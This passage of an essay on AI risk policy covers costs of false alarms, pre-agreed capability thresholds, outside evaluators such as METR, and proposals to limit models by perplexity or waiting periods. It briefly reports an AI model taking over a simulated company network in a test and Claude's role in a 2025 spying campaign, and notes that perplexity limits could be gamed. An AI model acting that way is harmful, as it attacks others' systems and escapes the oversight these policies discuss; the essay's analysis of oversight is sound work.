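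New evidence can change whether shelving the model is justified. In the cold fusion arithmetic, one independent confirmation raised the chance from 15% to 65%, which would justify shelving the model if nobody had taken any other precaution. But if the suppliers have had a head start, shelving prevents only the remaining $500 million of damage, so it is worth its cost only if the chance is above 80%. A second confirmation, which raised the chance to 95%, would be enough. So it makes sense to take the cheap precaution at once and use the time to check whether the expensive one is necessary.

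The rule works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is the end of humanity, even a tiny *p* seems to justify any precaution, and a crank's warning would justify as much as an expert's. People then have to ask whether any evidence supports the probability and whether the precaution would reduce it. A precaution can also do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did in 1976.

### Reasons to hold back

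At a 15% probability, 85 out of every 100 warnings are false, and people who have heard 85 false warnings may ignore the next one. The rule can include this cost. If a false alarm does *T* dollars' worth of damage to trust, officials should act when

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

In the hospital example, the head start is still worth it unless *T* is more than about $76 million. If the danger proved imaginary, quietly giving suppliers a head start would hardly damage trust, while a televised announcement that hospitals were about to fail would damage it much more. This is a good reason to keep early precautions modest and to state the odds plainly, so that a warning that proves wrong doesn't look like a lie.

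People who build AI may also gain from alarming claims, which advertise how powerful their products are. When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model for safety, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the same essay contained other news, but investors evidently did not punish the company for its caution. This motive is a reason to give less weight to a company's own claims, but not to an outside tester's findings.

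The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that technology moves as quickly as enthusiasts think. He argues in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (8 November 2026) that all new technologies need decades of sustained effort to become practical. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, but the separate condenser that made them efficient enough for general use came 57 years later. He also argues that successful technologies eventually stop being the best answer to new problems. Steam failed in cars and was never suitable for aircraft. Today's learning methods could also reach that point, though he says nobody knows when.

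Brooks's history is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume current methods will solve everything, but a much weaker reason to expect a long wait for dangerous AI. By his own account, people have been developing machine learning for 80 years, so the decades of effort may already be over. His argument is also about what AI will do next, so it doesn't address some warnings, which are about what AI can do now. For example, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in April.

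Mukunda (2026) makes the related argument, in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, that intelligence alone can't remove physical bottlenecks. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while about 80% went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Factories can't be built overnight, and curing cancer requires experiments on living things that take years to respond. The argument is convincing for dangers that need factories or laboratories, and these delays might give governments years of extra warning. It is less reassuring about hacking, which requires little more than a computer and a network connection.

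### Thresholds agreed in advance

Deciding beforehand what will count as a warning sign is one way to avoid a fresh argument over each one. Holden Karnofsky set out this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help from it. Anthropic published a policy like this in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

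The "if" depends on a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm. A result that reaches a pre-agreed threshold triggers the "then". Such a threshold is the nearest thing to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible, because everyone knows in advance what the signal is and how they should respond.

Sceptics who think AI will never pass a given test can readily agree to act if it does, because they expect never to have to. The US Army's contract with the Wrights had a similar appeal for doubters, since the Army had to pay only if the aeroplane passed its trials. Agreeing on the test first also leaves the losing side little room to dispute the result, as in the ImageNet contest, where all entries were scored on the same images.

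Test results can be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people to make weapons. Treating an uncertain result as positive was sensible, and it follows the rule for acting under doubt when the protections impose a fairly small burden. A developer that had committed to a much more burdensome response would be tempted to treat the same result as negative.

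A test can also be run on the wrong version of a model. If governments had agreed to act once a model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack in at least half its attempts, the institute's results in April would not have triggered action. The institute was testing an early version of Mythos Preview that fell short of half, while Anthropic's partners already had a stronger version that met the threshold.

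The companies that write these policies also grade their own tests and can change their own thresholds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes moving some of this power to the state through mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block unacceptably risky models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block models but expects contested judgment calls because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to agree on whether a model is safe.

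### Outside evaluators

A threshold is of little use if nobody outside the company can see the results. Most of the evidence of Claude's role in the 2025 spying campaign is in Anthropic's own records, just as the best evidence of the Wrights' flights stayed in Dayton. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

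METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carried out one of the first such inspections. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold details that might help its competitors, much the same reason the Wrights gave for refusing to send out photographs.

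METR's arrangement with Anthropic is still better than what the Aero Club had in 1905, when members had to decide whether three witnesses had fooled Henry Weaver, whom few of them knew. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word. They still can't check its reasoning against the evidence, so someone who distrusts METR, or suspects it of growing too friendly with its hosts, will learn little from its conclusion.

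Access to the evidence doesn't settle every disagreement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers, from whom nothing was withheld, were uncertain too. On some questions, then, secrecy is only part of the difficulty, and decisive evidence may not exist yet even inside the company.

### A limit on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits for their models and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence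 becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) describes a series of steps, with safeguards required before each one.

Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to give a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Its loss is the average of

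−ln(probability the model gave to what actually came next)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexities.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that has kept falling as models improved, while many benchmarks became too easy to be useful. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing information to its own disadvantage and thought perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

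On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published its figures and explained why he doubted loss as a measure. He pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a limit based only on loss would have treated them the same. Lorica also reports two problems that Anthropic sees in a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use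 the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that companies could game a limit on perplexity. For example, someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, and would be good to have alongside other measures.

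Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had already named the neglect of later training as a difficulty. Both companies accept that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before going further. They disagree about how to measure how far a developer has gone, which is a more manageable dispute than whether AI is dangerous at all.

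### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic has also started to slow down on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. So a company took a costly precaution without a fire alarm to justify it, which is more than Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect.

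The six-week delay may not gain much time. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks that is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can begin in January with better methods. But the delay was mainly meant to make one model safer and harder to steal, and the estimate doesn't include that benefit.

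As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect, if companies kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
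|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3½–5 months |

These figures come from a model of unprecedented events, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are, but their relative sizes are still informative. A short wait repeated for every new AI model seems to have a larger effect than a single long pause in training, because it slows each model's contribution to building the next.

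Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait so inadequate that he can hardly find words for it. Even if superintelligence is six generations of Claude away, six such waits would total only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the company's broader strategy of leading the field in the hope of pulling its rivals towards safer habits, because staying in the lead also encourages them to go faster.

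Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In September he wrote that an extra year or two now, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far longer than America's lead over China, and so wants a pause followed by an international agreement. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would provide a useful fraction of the time required if Amodei is right, but hardly any of it if Lifland is.
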